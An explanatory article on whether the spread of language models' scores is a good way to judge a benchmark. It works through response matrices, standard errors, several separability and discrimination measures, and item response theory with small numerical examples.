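# Judging a benchmark by how widely it spreads models' scores

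## How a benchmark turns answers into scores

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give it to many AI models to compare them. Most of these models today are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. The term comes from computer hardware, where benchmarks helped buyers choose between competing machines (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, *More than Marketing?*, 2024).

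One common way to choose among the many AI benchmarks is to look at the spread of their scores, meaning how far apart the models' scores are. A benchmark looks informative if a weak model gets 20% and a strong one 90%, and looks like a waste of computing time if every model gets 97%. Designers of exams for people judge individual questions in much the same way, using a measure called item discrimination. Whether spread is a good way to judge a benchmark depends on how the scores are produced and what they will be used for.

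### From answers to a table of marks

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. In GSM8K, for instance, each item is a grade-school mathematics word problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish the ability being measured, the task and the metric, which people tend to confuse. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly, so the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric then marks each answer by checking whether it exactly matches the correct one.

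Exact matching is by far the most common metric, used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review. It does not suit tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real faults in software projects and evaluators run tests on the code it writes. For some other benchmarks, a second language model grades the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, warns that the choice of grader can change the score considerably.

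However answers are graded, a model usually gets a 1 for each item it answers correctly and a 0 for each it gets wrong. A response matrix is a table of these marks, with one row per model and one column per item. Statisticians write X<sub>ij</sub> for the mark of model i on item j. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, treats this table as the common form of every AI evaluation and gives the sizes of dozens of them. SWE-bench Verified has 134 rows and 500 columns. MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns, while CyBench, a set of computer-security challenges, has 8 rows and 40 columns. One benchmark can also yield several matrices. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gets 53 from two multilingual benchmarks by splitting both by language and one of them by subject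 as well.

Real matrices are less tidy than the definition. A model may answer the same question differently on two tries, so evaluators often ask several times and enter the share of right answers instead of a 0 or 1. On tasks that take many steps, a model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step, so its row describes the model and scaffold together. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some cells are also empty. LiveCodeBench, which adds new programming problems over time, has a matrix only 88.8% full because older models took an earlier, shorter version. If each model is scored by its average over the problems it took, the averages come from somewhat different tests.

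A very small matrix is enough to show the arithmetic. Five models, A to E, take a benchmark of four items:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model's score is the sum of its row or, on most published leaderboards, that sum divided by the number of items. Model B scores 3 out of 4, or 75%. The two forms give the same information, because the percentage is the average of the marks.

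The mean of the five scores is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2.2. The variance measures how spread out the scores are by averaging their squared distances from the mean. The distances are 1.8, 0.8, −0.2, −1.2 and −1.2, and their squares add up to 6.8, so the variance is 6.8 / 5 = 1.36. Statisticians who treat the five models as a sample from a larger population divide by 4 instead, which gives a variance of 1.70, but 5 is the right divisor when the five are the whole group of interest. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 1.17. It is in the same unit as the scores, so a typical model in this group lies a little over one item from the mean. On the percentage scale, the standard deviation is 1.17 / 4, or about 29 percentage points. Variance and standard deviation are two of several measures of spread.

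Models D and E have the same score but got different items right. D got the item that almost every model got, while E missed that one and got item 4, which B, C and D all failed. Anyone who sees only the last column will miss this difference. This happens often because evaluators routinely discard the individual marks after computing the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) sets out to change that habit. Its researchers built OpenEval, an open archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

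### Why a score is an estimate

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out, almost nobody cares about those particular 500 questions. People report the 86% because they expect it to hold for more questions of the same kind and to indicate some general ability, such as reasoning or coding. The first expectation is a problem for ordinary statistics, and the second is a question of validity, meaning whether scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

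Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a very large, unseen pool of possible items. The score estimates the model's true success rate over the whole pool. Another draw of 500 items would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores would typically vary from draw to draw.

For marks of 0 and 1 the derivation is short. Let p be the model's success rate over the pool. The mark on a random item is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The average of n independent marks has a variance n times smaller. The standard error is the square root of that:

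standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, evaluators use the observed score instead. With 430 of 500 answers right, the estimated standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval Miller recommends extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, here from 83% to 89%. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three scores on a short and a longer benchmark.

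| Score | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so using ten times as many items reduces it only by a factor of about three. Epoch AI ran a single model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, under different prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which would cover several places on a leaderboard, but the differences were not statistically significant. At 77% on 198 items, the standard error is 3 points, so two scores can differ by 6 points by chance.

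How much we can trust the formula depends on how the items were collected. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for reading a score as an estimate of this kind: the items are independent of the models, which rules out models that saw the items in training; each item is drawn independently from the same population; and there are enough items. According to the paper, weaker versions of these conditions can also suffice, though in some cases they require more items.

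Benchmark items are often neither random nor independent draws. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and many used whatever items were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, and the standard error does not account for this. Items can also be related. MGSM has 2,500 items, but these are 250 grade-school problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. For Anthropic's models on MGSM, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all items as independent, and 1.62 points when accounting for the groups of translated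 problems.

On very short benchmarks, the standard error formula can understate the uncertainty in a score. Model A in the small matrix got all four items right, so p = 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with an even chance on every item would also get all four right one time in sixteen. The 1.96 rule rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual method for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. One of its examples is a 20-question test in which models spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. A model that would succeed on 86% of all such questions still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

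A benchmark score can also be used to estimate either of two quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency's summary of a 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these items) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar items). The simple formula suits generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed and only the model's inconsistency between tries remains. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the benchmark's items while the evidence for a difference on similar items stays weak. Most leaderboard readers presumably want to know about similar items, so they need the larger uncertainty. They will often have to calculate it themselves, because only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty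 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard deviation of the five scores, 1.17 items, measures how far apart the models are on one set of items, while the standard error measures how much one model's score would vary from one set of items to another. Model C, which scored 2 out of 4, has a standard error of 25 percentage points, or one item. On a test this short, the uncertainty in one model's score is nearly as large as the spread between models.

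### What people do with scores

The most familiar use of a score is to rank models. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the public leaderboard among the four components of a benchmark, along with the problem, the data and the metric. Miller remarks that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against them, and found that all of them treated scores as a way to compare models. The group was small and based entirely in the United States, but people in other fields probably use scores this way too.

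Researchers also use scores to track progress over time. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted common tests in the late 1980s because its officials had to decide whether the projects they funded were making progress. Researchers built their models on public data, and DARPA had the models scored on data they had not been trained on. Researchers later tested new methods for years on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, until the best methods reached 99.87% accuracy and had almost no room left to improve.

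Developers also use scores internally to choose between training recipes. Training a large model twice just to compare two collections of text would be too expensive, so they usually train a small model on each collection, see which scores higher, and expect large models to rank in the same order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examines this practice.

The remaining use is to decide whether one model meets a standard. A hospital may want to know if a model is accurate enough for a certain task, and a government may want to know if a model could help an attacker break into computer systems. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists comparing models and assessing such a misuse risk as separate reasons to run an evaluation, and advises evaluators to settle the reason before they pick a benchmark. One policy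 researcher told Hardy and colleagues that this work requires knowing "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". The people they spoke to in product and policy work mostly found existing benchmarks inadequate for it. They could reject a model because of a low score, but a high score was rarely enough for them to approve one.

Ranking models, tracking progress and choosing a recipe all depend on differences between scores. If models A to E had each got three items right, nobody could rank them, and the result would give no reason to prefer one recipe to another. Checking models against a fixed standard may not require any differences. Suppose the standard is 90% on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and five models all score 94%. The spread is zero, but each model exceeds the standard by more than five standard errors, so a buyer can conclude that any of the five will do,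 at least on this benchmark. With only 100 items, 94% would be fewer than two standard errors above the standard, which would leave some doubt, so the number of items still matters. Specialists in educational testing call a test with a fixed standard criterion-referenced.

The standard deviation of 1.17 in the small matrix might reflect real differences in skill between the five models, chance, since there are only four items, or just the choice to include a model as weak as D. We can't tell which from the standard deviation alone. When does a wide spread of scores show that a benchmark is useful?

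## The argument for spread, and the formulas that measure it

The case for grading benchmarks by the spread of their scores has four steps:

1. People run a benchmark to tell models apart.
2. If all the models get the same score, nobody can tell them apart by it.
3. So the further apart the scores lie, the more people learn about the models.
4. So a benchmark's spread can serve as a grade for the benchmark itself.

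Researchers who use spread in this way rarely write out every step of the argument, but they do give reasons. In *AutoBencher*, an early statement of the idea, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) ask for benchmarks on which existing models' accuracies are "spread apart", a property they call separability. They want this because of noise: when two models score almost the same, a small change, such as leaving out some of the items, can reverse their order. On a benchmark of 500 items, scores of 86% and 85% are less than one standard error apart, so another 500 items could easily put the second model ahead, which is very unlikely with scores of 86% and 60%.

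Other researchers put the point more strongly. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) compared 12 tests of the spatial understanding that robots need. They argue that a benchmark on which every model gets nearly the same score "orders them by noise" and adds nothing to a leaderboard, however distinctive the ability it tests. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) describe a system that generates new tests of models' safety, security and privacy. They call a benchmark that ranks models consistently but separates none of them "not half-useful but useless".

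They also give an example of what a narrow spread can hide. On an existing collection of safety tests, Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 93.3% and 92.2%, respectively. On newly generated harmful prompts, the smaller model responded safely 93.8% of the time and the larger one only 85.5%. A developer who had seen only the first pair of scores would have had little reason to worry about the larger model. However, the new prompts also differ from the old ones in content, so part of the wider gap may come from testing something else.

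The argument for spread is strongest when the benchmarks are otherwise alike. Suppose two benchmarks test the same ability with the same number of items, and the same models take both. Scores run from 40% to 80% on one and from 58% to 62% on the other. The noise is about equal, because the usual standard error depends only on the score and the number of items. The wider benchmark will therefore put more pairs of models in an order that would stay the same if the items were drawn again, so it is the better choice for ranking models. The argument is weaker when the benchmarks differ in other ways, because each of its steps then has a weak point.

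People sometimes run a benchmark only to check each model against a fixed standard, not to tell models apart. Equal scores can also be correct. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ask what to conclude when a leading model and a much smaller one score almost the same. The scores alone don't show whether the two models are similarly capable or the benchmark is unable to distinguish them.

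We don't always learn more about models from a benchmark that spreads their scores more widely. Noise also spreads scores, so models can score far apart by luck on a test with very few items. A few weak models can widen the range while the strong ones, which most buyers are choosing between, score close together near the maximum. Scores may also differ for a reason unrelated to the ability people want to measure.

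Spread depends on which models took the test as well as on the benchmark, but the last step treats it as a property of the benchmark alone. That step also assumes that spread is a single quantity, though the formulas in use define it differently.

### Distance from the average

Li and colleagues measure separability by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a model's score and the mean score. If s<sub>i</sub> is the score of model i, m is the mean and n is the number of models, then:

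mean absolute deviation = ( |s<sub>1</sub> − m| + |s<sub>2</sub> − m| + … + |s<sub>n</sub> − m| ) / n

Models A to E in the small matrix scored 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 out of 4, with a mean of 2.2. Their distances from the mean add up to 5.2, so the mean absolute deviation is 1.04 items, or 26 percentage points. The standard deviation is a little larger, at 29 points, because squaring gives more weight to models far from the mean.

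In AutoBencher, a language model proposes topics and writes questions about them with the help of a source such as Wikipedia. Li and colleagues then look for the topic with the highest sum of novelty, difficulty and separability, with separability multiplied by ten to bring the three terms to a similar size. The models' scores lay on average 1.1 points from their mean on existing economics questions and 2.6 points from it on AutoBencher's.

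Developers have also used the measure to recommend a new benchmark. *GuessBench* (2025), which introduces a test for models that work with images as well as text, reports a separability of 0.183, meaning that models' scores are on average about 18 points from the mean. The paper notes that this is 2.86 times the figure for MathVista and 7.96 times the figure for HallusionBench, both established tests.

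### Dividing by the average

A gap of five points may seem large on a test where models average 10% and small on one where they average 90%. One way to allow for this is to divide the spread by the mean score. Qian and colleagues do so in their Discriminability Score, which they calculated for 15 benchmarks from the results of 11 models:

Discriminability Score = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

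They regard a value above 0.4 as good and a value below 0.2 as a sign that the benchmark hardly separates models. They advise developers to aim for more than 0.2. For models A to E, the standard deviation over the mean is 1.17 / 2.2 = 0.53. Nine of the ten pairs have different scores, so the Discriminability Score is 0.53 × √0.9, or about 0.50. That counts as good even though the test has only four items, because the formula does not include the number of items.

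Navasardyan and Davtyan use the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. It is 0 when everyone has the same income, or here when every model has the same score:

Gini coefficient = (average gap between two models drawn at random) / (2 × mean)

The draw allows the same model to come up twice, in which case the gap is zero.

Suppose three models score 85%, 90% and 95%. The mean is 90, the standard deviation is 4.08 points, and every pair is more than 2 points apart. The Discriminability Score is 4.08 / 90, or about 0.05, which is far below the cut-off for a benchmark that separates models. If we write the same results as error rates of 15%, 10% and 5%, the standard deviation is still 4.08 points but the mean is 10, so the Discriminability Score is about 0.41, which counts as good, even though the models gave the same answers. The Gini coefficient also rises,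 from 0.025 to 0.22. Both measures rise by a factor of nine, which is the mean accuracy divided by the mean error rate.

Always using the natural form doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers use both forms. For tests with harmful requests, Deniz and colleagues report how often a model responds safely, while Li and colleagues report how often the harmful request succeeds.

The choice of form also matters for real benchmarks. The next table uses the scores that Qian and colleagues published for the 11 models on ARC (science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFBench (following instructions). The last column gives their measure recalculated from error rates.

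| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Standard deviation (points) | Mean absolute deviation (points) | Discriminability Score from accuracies | Discriminability Score from error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 57% to 95% | 10.8 | 7.7 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 49% to 87% | 11.9 | 9.1 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| IFBench | 11% to 33% | 7.8 | 6.7 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

IFBench has the smallest spread of the three in percentage points but the highest Discriminability Score, because its mean is only 23%. The order reverses when the score is computed from error rates, and ARC goes from worst to best.

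The same thing happens in the audit of spatial benchmarks. Two of the 12, SAT (not the college entrance exam) and MindCube, both have a standard deviation of 11.7 points. The Gini coefficients that Navasardyan and Davtyan report for them differ, at 0.097 for SAT and 0.153 for MindCube, because models average 69% on SAT and 42% on MindCube. If computed from error rates, the coefficients would be 0.21 for SAT and 0.11 for MindCube.

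This affects which benchmarks they recommend. They build a short list one benchmark at a time, starting with the one that has the highest Gini coefficient, a pointing test called RefSpatial-Bench. If they had used error rates, they would have started with SAT, which came seventh. They checked that the list stays mostly the same with a different starting benchmark, but they acknowledge that they did not try another measure of spread.

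Dividing by the mean accuracy can be defended because it lowers the grade of easy benchmarks, on which models have little room left to improve. Navasardyan and Davtyan want to penalise such benchmarks. But a measure that combines spread with difficulty can give a benchmark a high grade just for being hard. If ten models got nothing right on a 20-item test and an eleventh got one item right, the test's Discriminability Score would be 1.35. The highest score among the 15 real benchmarks was 0.79, even though this test would separate only one model from the others, by a single item.

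### Counting pairs of models

Another approach is to count how many pairs of models a benchmark separates:

pair share = (pairs of models further apart than a threshold) / (all pairs of models)

A set of n models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Deniz and colleagues set the threshold at 1 percentage point. The pair share is the same for accuracies and error rates, because the gap between two models is the same in both. Once a gap exceeds the threshold, the pair share does not depend on its size. Scores of 48%, 50% and 52% give a pair share of 1, and so do scores of 10%, 50% and 90%.

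The result can therefore depend heavily on the threshold. On the SSP-Bench test of whether models state false facts, 92% of model pairs are more than half a point apart, but only 62% are more than 3 points apart, because all the models except one score between 85.6% and 92.9%. The exception scores 46.4%. On the privacy test, where scores are less crowded, the share falls only from 98% to 87%.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold at 2% of each benchmark's observed range, the distance between the lowest and highest scores. For a benchmark with scores from 20% to 80%, the threshold is 1.2 percentage points. This filters out gaps that are small relative to the range, but a gap that is small in absolute terms can still pass.

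If three models score 95.0%, 95.5% and 96.0%, the range is 1 point and the threshold is 0.02 points. All three pairs differ by more than that, so the benchmark gets a pair share of 1, the highest possible. On a 200-item test, each model would be only one right answer ahead of the next, and the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, three times the gap between neighbouring models. The pair share would still be 1 if the scores were proportionally closer together, because the threshold would shrink with them.

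Zhu and colleagues use a second measure, which does shrink when scores are close together. It is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles (the scores below which roughly 10% and 90% of the models fall), divided by 100. Leaving out the extremes keeps one unusually weak or strong model from determining the result. For the three scores near 95%, the gap is only 0.8 points.

The table compares all six measures on the same three sets of scores.

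| Measure | 85, 90, 95 (accuracies) | 15, 10, 5 (same results as error rates) | 95.0, 95.5, 96.0 (accuracies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Discriminability Score | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Pair share, threshold of 1 point | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair share, threshold of 2% of the range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th-to-90th percentile gap (points) | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |

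A shrinking threshold can also make real benchmarks look better than they are. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, has a pair share of 1.0, even though Zhu and colleagues count it as saturated, meaning that current models score close to the maximum. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, has a lower pair share, 0.91, although its percentile gap is more than twice as wide (30 points against 12).

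The number of models explains part of this. Only four of the models in their data have a HumanEval score, which makes six pairs, and all six happen to exceed the threshold. Humanity's Last Exam has 56 models and 1,540 pairs, so some pairs are bound to be close. The researchers mention that the pair share is coarse when few models have taken a benchmark. With three models, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

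They also tested other thresholds, from 0.5% to 5% of the range, and their overall ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, which gives some support to the choice of 2%. But every threshold was a share of the range, so the test does not address the problem with scores that are all close together.

None of these six measures takes the number of items into account. Other measures do, for example by dividing the spread by an estimate of the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio) or by counting the pairs of models whose error bars do not overlap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) uses a related method, which resamples the results and checks how consistently the same model wins in each pair.

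### Percentage points are also a choice

The mean absolute deviation and the percentile gap depend on the scale used for scores, even though they give the same result for accuracies and error rates. Both treat a percentage point as the same amount everywhere on the scale, and there are reasons not to.

Suppose two models score 50% and 60% on one benchmark, and 95% and 98% on another. The gap in points is larger on the first benchmark, 10 against 3. But the better model makes 20% fewer errors than the other on the first benchmark (40 instead of 50 per 100 items) and 60% fewer on the second (2 instead of 5). Either comparison is reasonable, and the choice depends on whether we want to know how many more tasks the better model will complete or how much of the remaining error it removes.

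Some benchmarks have no natural zero. GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks, rates models with Elo, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. Zhu and colleagues convert scores with no fixed maximum to a scale of 0 to 100 by dividing them by 1.25 times the highest score, which puts the best model at 80. Ratings of 1000, 1200 and 1600 would become 50, 60 and 80, a range of 30 points. If we add 1000 to each rating, every prediction about which model would win stays the same, but the converted ratings become about 62, 68 and 80, a range of 18 points. The researchers tried other factors between 1.10 and 1.50 and their ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but this does not test the effect of moving the zero.

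Raw spread therefore depends on the scale researchers choose. They can compare the spread of two benchmarks only after choosing a scale for both and explaining why equal distances on it matter equally. The choice makes little difference when the benchmarks measure the same ability, test the same models and produce scores in the same region. It matters most when one benchmark is easy and the other hard, as with ARC and IFBench.

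### Spread as one criterion among several

Most of these researchers use other criteria alongside spread. Li and colleagues also want a benchmark to cover important topics, to be difficult, and to produce rankings that earlier benchmarks would not predict. *The Measure of All Measures*, a paper on the quality of language-model benchmarks, combines separability with hardness and diversity.

The formulas differ in whether other strengths can make up for a lack of spread. Li and colleagues add their criteria together, so a benchmark can have a high total even if its spread is narrow. Navasardyan and Davtyan multiply the Gini coefficient by a measure of how little a benchmark repeats the others on the list, so that a benchmark with no spread gets zero. Deniz and colleagues combine the pair share with stability, a measure of how well the rankings agree when they generate the test again. They use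 the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is also zero when either part is zero. Giving zero to a benchmark with no spread makes sense if people only want to rank models, but not if they want to check models against a fixed standard.

Qian and colleagues add. Their overall grade for a benchmark has three parts:

- The Discriminability Score counts for 30%.
- Agreement with other benchmarks counts for another 30%. It measures how closely the benchmark's ranking of models matches the rankings from benchmarks in the same field.
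- Alignment with model size counts for 40%. It is high when a smaller model seldom gets an item right that a larger model of the same family gets wrong.

ARC has the lowest Discriminability Score of the 15 benchmarks, 0.11, but ranks fourth with a grade of 0.65 because it has the best alignment with model size. AIME 2024 has the highest grade, 0.79. It is a mathematics competition on which the 11 models scored between 0% and 53%.

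The choice of scale still affects the grade, even though spread has a weight of only 30%. The other two parts depend only on which models did better, so they stay the same if we switch to error rates. The Discriminability Score changes, which raises ARC's grade to about 0.84, the highest of the 15, and lowers AIME 2024's to about 0.62.

Zhu and colleagues have the widest data: developer-reported scores for 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They graded 158 benchmarks with an index that has three parts. The table gives the weight of each part, first for that data and then for a June 2026 update with 133 models and 185 benchmarks.

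| Part of the index | What it measures | Weight, April 2026 | Weight, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Spread: the pair share and the percentile gap together | 32.63% | 32.72% |
| Anti-saturation | How far models are from the maximum score, with more weight on strong models and a small allowance for recent progress | 35.74% | 37.45% |
| Impact | How many models have a reported score, with more weight on strong models | 31.63% | 29.83% |

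The discrimination score, which measures spread, makes up about a third of the grade. Leaving it out moved benchmarks by 15.5 places in the ranking on average, and moved one by 49. The other parts of the grade can also correct a misleading discrimination score. HumanEval gets 0.55 for discrimination and MMLU-Pro gets 0.46, even though 47 models have taken MMLU-Pro and its percentile gap is slightly wider. But MMLU-Pro ranks 57th overall and HumanEval 113th, because strong models more often report MMLU-Pro.

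To check their index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated with five that developers still use to test their strongest models. The average grade was 0.225 for the saturated group and 0.605 for the other. This gap is partly built in, since anti-saturation is one of the index's three parts. But discrimination alone also separates the groups. Its highest value among the saturated benchmarks is 0.55 (HumanEval), and its lowest among the others is 0.66 (Humanity's Last Exam). So spread identifies benchmarks that have become too easy, at least in clear cases. It is less clear that it can rank the many benchmarks in between, and the researchers say they have no independent measure of a benchmark's quality to test the index against.

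The weights are also calculated from spread. A part of the index gets more weight if benchmarks differ more on it and if it has less in common with the other two parts. If every benchmark had the same anti-saturation value, anti-saturation would have a weight of zero. This is the argument for spread again, with benchmarks in place of models and criteria in place of benchmarks. It has the same gap, because how much benchmarks differ on a criterion does not show how much that criterion matters to people choosing a benchmark.

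## Item discrimination: what one question contributes to the spread

A benchmark score is a sum of marks on individual items, so the spread in scores comes from the items, and some contribute far more than others. An item that every model gets right adds one to every total and leaves the gaps between models unchanged, while an item that only the stronger models get right puts them further ahead. Item discrimination is how closely success on an item is associated with being a stronger test taker. Exam designers have measured it since at least the 1930s, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. These methods differ from one another mainly in how they define "stronger".

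### The top group against the bottom group

The simplest measure needs only a subtraction. Rank the test takers by total score, take a group from the top and an equally large group from the bottom, and compare how many in each got the item right:

discrimination index = p<sub>U</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>

Here p<sub>U</sub> and p<sub>L</sub> are the shares of the upper and lower groups that answered correctly. The index is 1 if everyone in the upper group and nobody in the lower group got the item right. It is 0 if both groups did equally well, and negative if the lower group did better.

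The usual group size is 27% of the test takers, which the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed in 1939. Smaller groups taken from the top and bottom have average scores that are further apart, but those averages are more affected by luck. If total scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom 10% are 3.5 standard deviations apart, while those of the top and bottom halves are only 1.6 apart. Noise in a group's average falls with the square root of the group's size, so the best size maximises the gap times that square root. This product peaks at 27%, where the gap is 2.4 standard deviations. It is less than 1% below the peak at 33%, and 11 to 13% below at 10% or 50%.

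Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Dimension-corrected discrimination index*, notes that Kelley's figure is best only for bell-shaped scores on a test of medium difficulty, as Kelley pointed out at the time. Other researchers have since argued for 33%, and Metsämuuronen prefers 20%.

With few test takers, the group size matters much more. In the matrix of models A to E, 27% of five is about one, so the upper group is A and the lower group is either D or E, which tie for last. If we pick D, item 4 gets an index of 1 and item 1 gets 0. If we pick E, the two values swap. Groups of two avoid the tie because D and E are both in the lower group. The upper group is then A and B, and items 1 to 4 get 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.

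The index is also lower for very easy and very hard items. In Metsämuuronen's example with 15 test takers and groups of four, an item that separated strong from weak takers perfectly still got only 0.75. This would happen if, for instance, only the top three takers could solve the item, because the fourth member of the upper group would fail it.

### Correlation with the total score

The index ignores everyone in the middle. A correlation uses all the test takers. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other. *Item-total correlation* is the usual name for the correlation between the mark on an item and the total score. For marks of 0 and 1 it reduces to:

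item-total correlation = (M<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>0</sub>) / σ<sub>t</sub> × √( p(1 − p) )

M<sub>1</sub> is the average total score of the models that got the item right, M<sub>0</sub> the average total of those that got it wrong, σ<sub>t</sub> the standard deviation of all the totals, and p the share of models that got the item right. Models A, B and C got item 2 right and averaged 3 points in total, while D and E got it wrong and averaged 1. The correlation for item 2 is therefore (3 − 1) / 1.17 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.84. The correlations for items 1, 3 and 4 are 0.51, 0.91 and 0.21.

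*Notes on the Rationale of Item Analysis*, an early paper on the method, treats this correlation as a measure of an item's validity. That only makes sense if the total score measures the intended ability well, because the formula includes no other measure of that ability.

Another problem with comparing an item to the total score is that the total includes the item itself. Even if the items on a test were unrelated and equally hard, each would have an item-total correlation of 1 / √n, where n is the number of items. On a test of 1,000 items that is a negligible 0.03, but on a test of four it is 0.5. Item 4's value of 0.21 is therefore lower than we would expect from an item unrelated to the others.

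The corrected version, the item-rest correlation, correlates models' marks on an item with their scores on all the other items. Model B scored 2 on items 1, 2 and 4 combined, so its rest score for item 3 is 2. The corrected values for items 1 to 4 are 0.20, 0.61, 0.76 and −0.21. The negative value for item 4 means that models that got it right did slightly worse on average on the other three items than models that got it wrong.

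Neither correlation has a fixed threshold for a good item. Verhelst (2004), in *Classical Test Theory*, warns that rules of thumb can mislead because the correlation depends strongly on how hard the item is. For example, an item might sort test takers perfectly, with everyone above some cut-off score getting it right and everyone below getting it wrong. If total scores follow a bell curve, the correlation is 0.80 when half the test takers are above the cut-off, but only 0.47 when 95% are.

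Verhelst also calls discrimination a "local property". A hard item that only the best students solve separates them from everyone else, but it cannot separate average students from weak ones, since both fail it. A single discrimination value for the item doesn't show where on the scale it separates students.

### The slope of an item's curve

Item response theory deals with this by giving each item a curve. The theory assumes that every test taker has an ability, written θ, and that the chance of a right answer rises with it. In the two-parameter logistic model, which Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out in detail, the chance is:

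P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the ability θ at which a test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is its discrimination. The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4, so a large a means that the chance of success climbs quickly as ability passes b. Birnbaum's version multiplies a by 1.7 to match an older model, so values of a from different papers are not always on the same scale.

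Under this model an item tells us most about takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. Item information measures how much:

item information = a² P(1 − P)

The chance of success changes with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single mark is P(1 − P), as for the standard error of a score. The formula for information is the rate squared, divided by the variance. Information is therefore high when a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the marks compared with the luck in them.

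The Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) illustrates the model with three items whose slopes are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6. The table gives the chance of success for test takers half a unit below and half a unit above each item's difficulty, and each item's information at two points on the curve.

| Slope a | Chance half a unit below b | Chance half a unit above b | Information where P = 0.5 | Information where P = 0.95 |
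|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 22% | 78% | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 68% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 43% | 57% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The steep item loses four fifths of its information when the test-taker is strong enough to have a 95% chance of answering correctly. At that ability, a flatter item with a slope of 1.1 would provide as much information if its difficulty matched the test-taker's ability.

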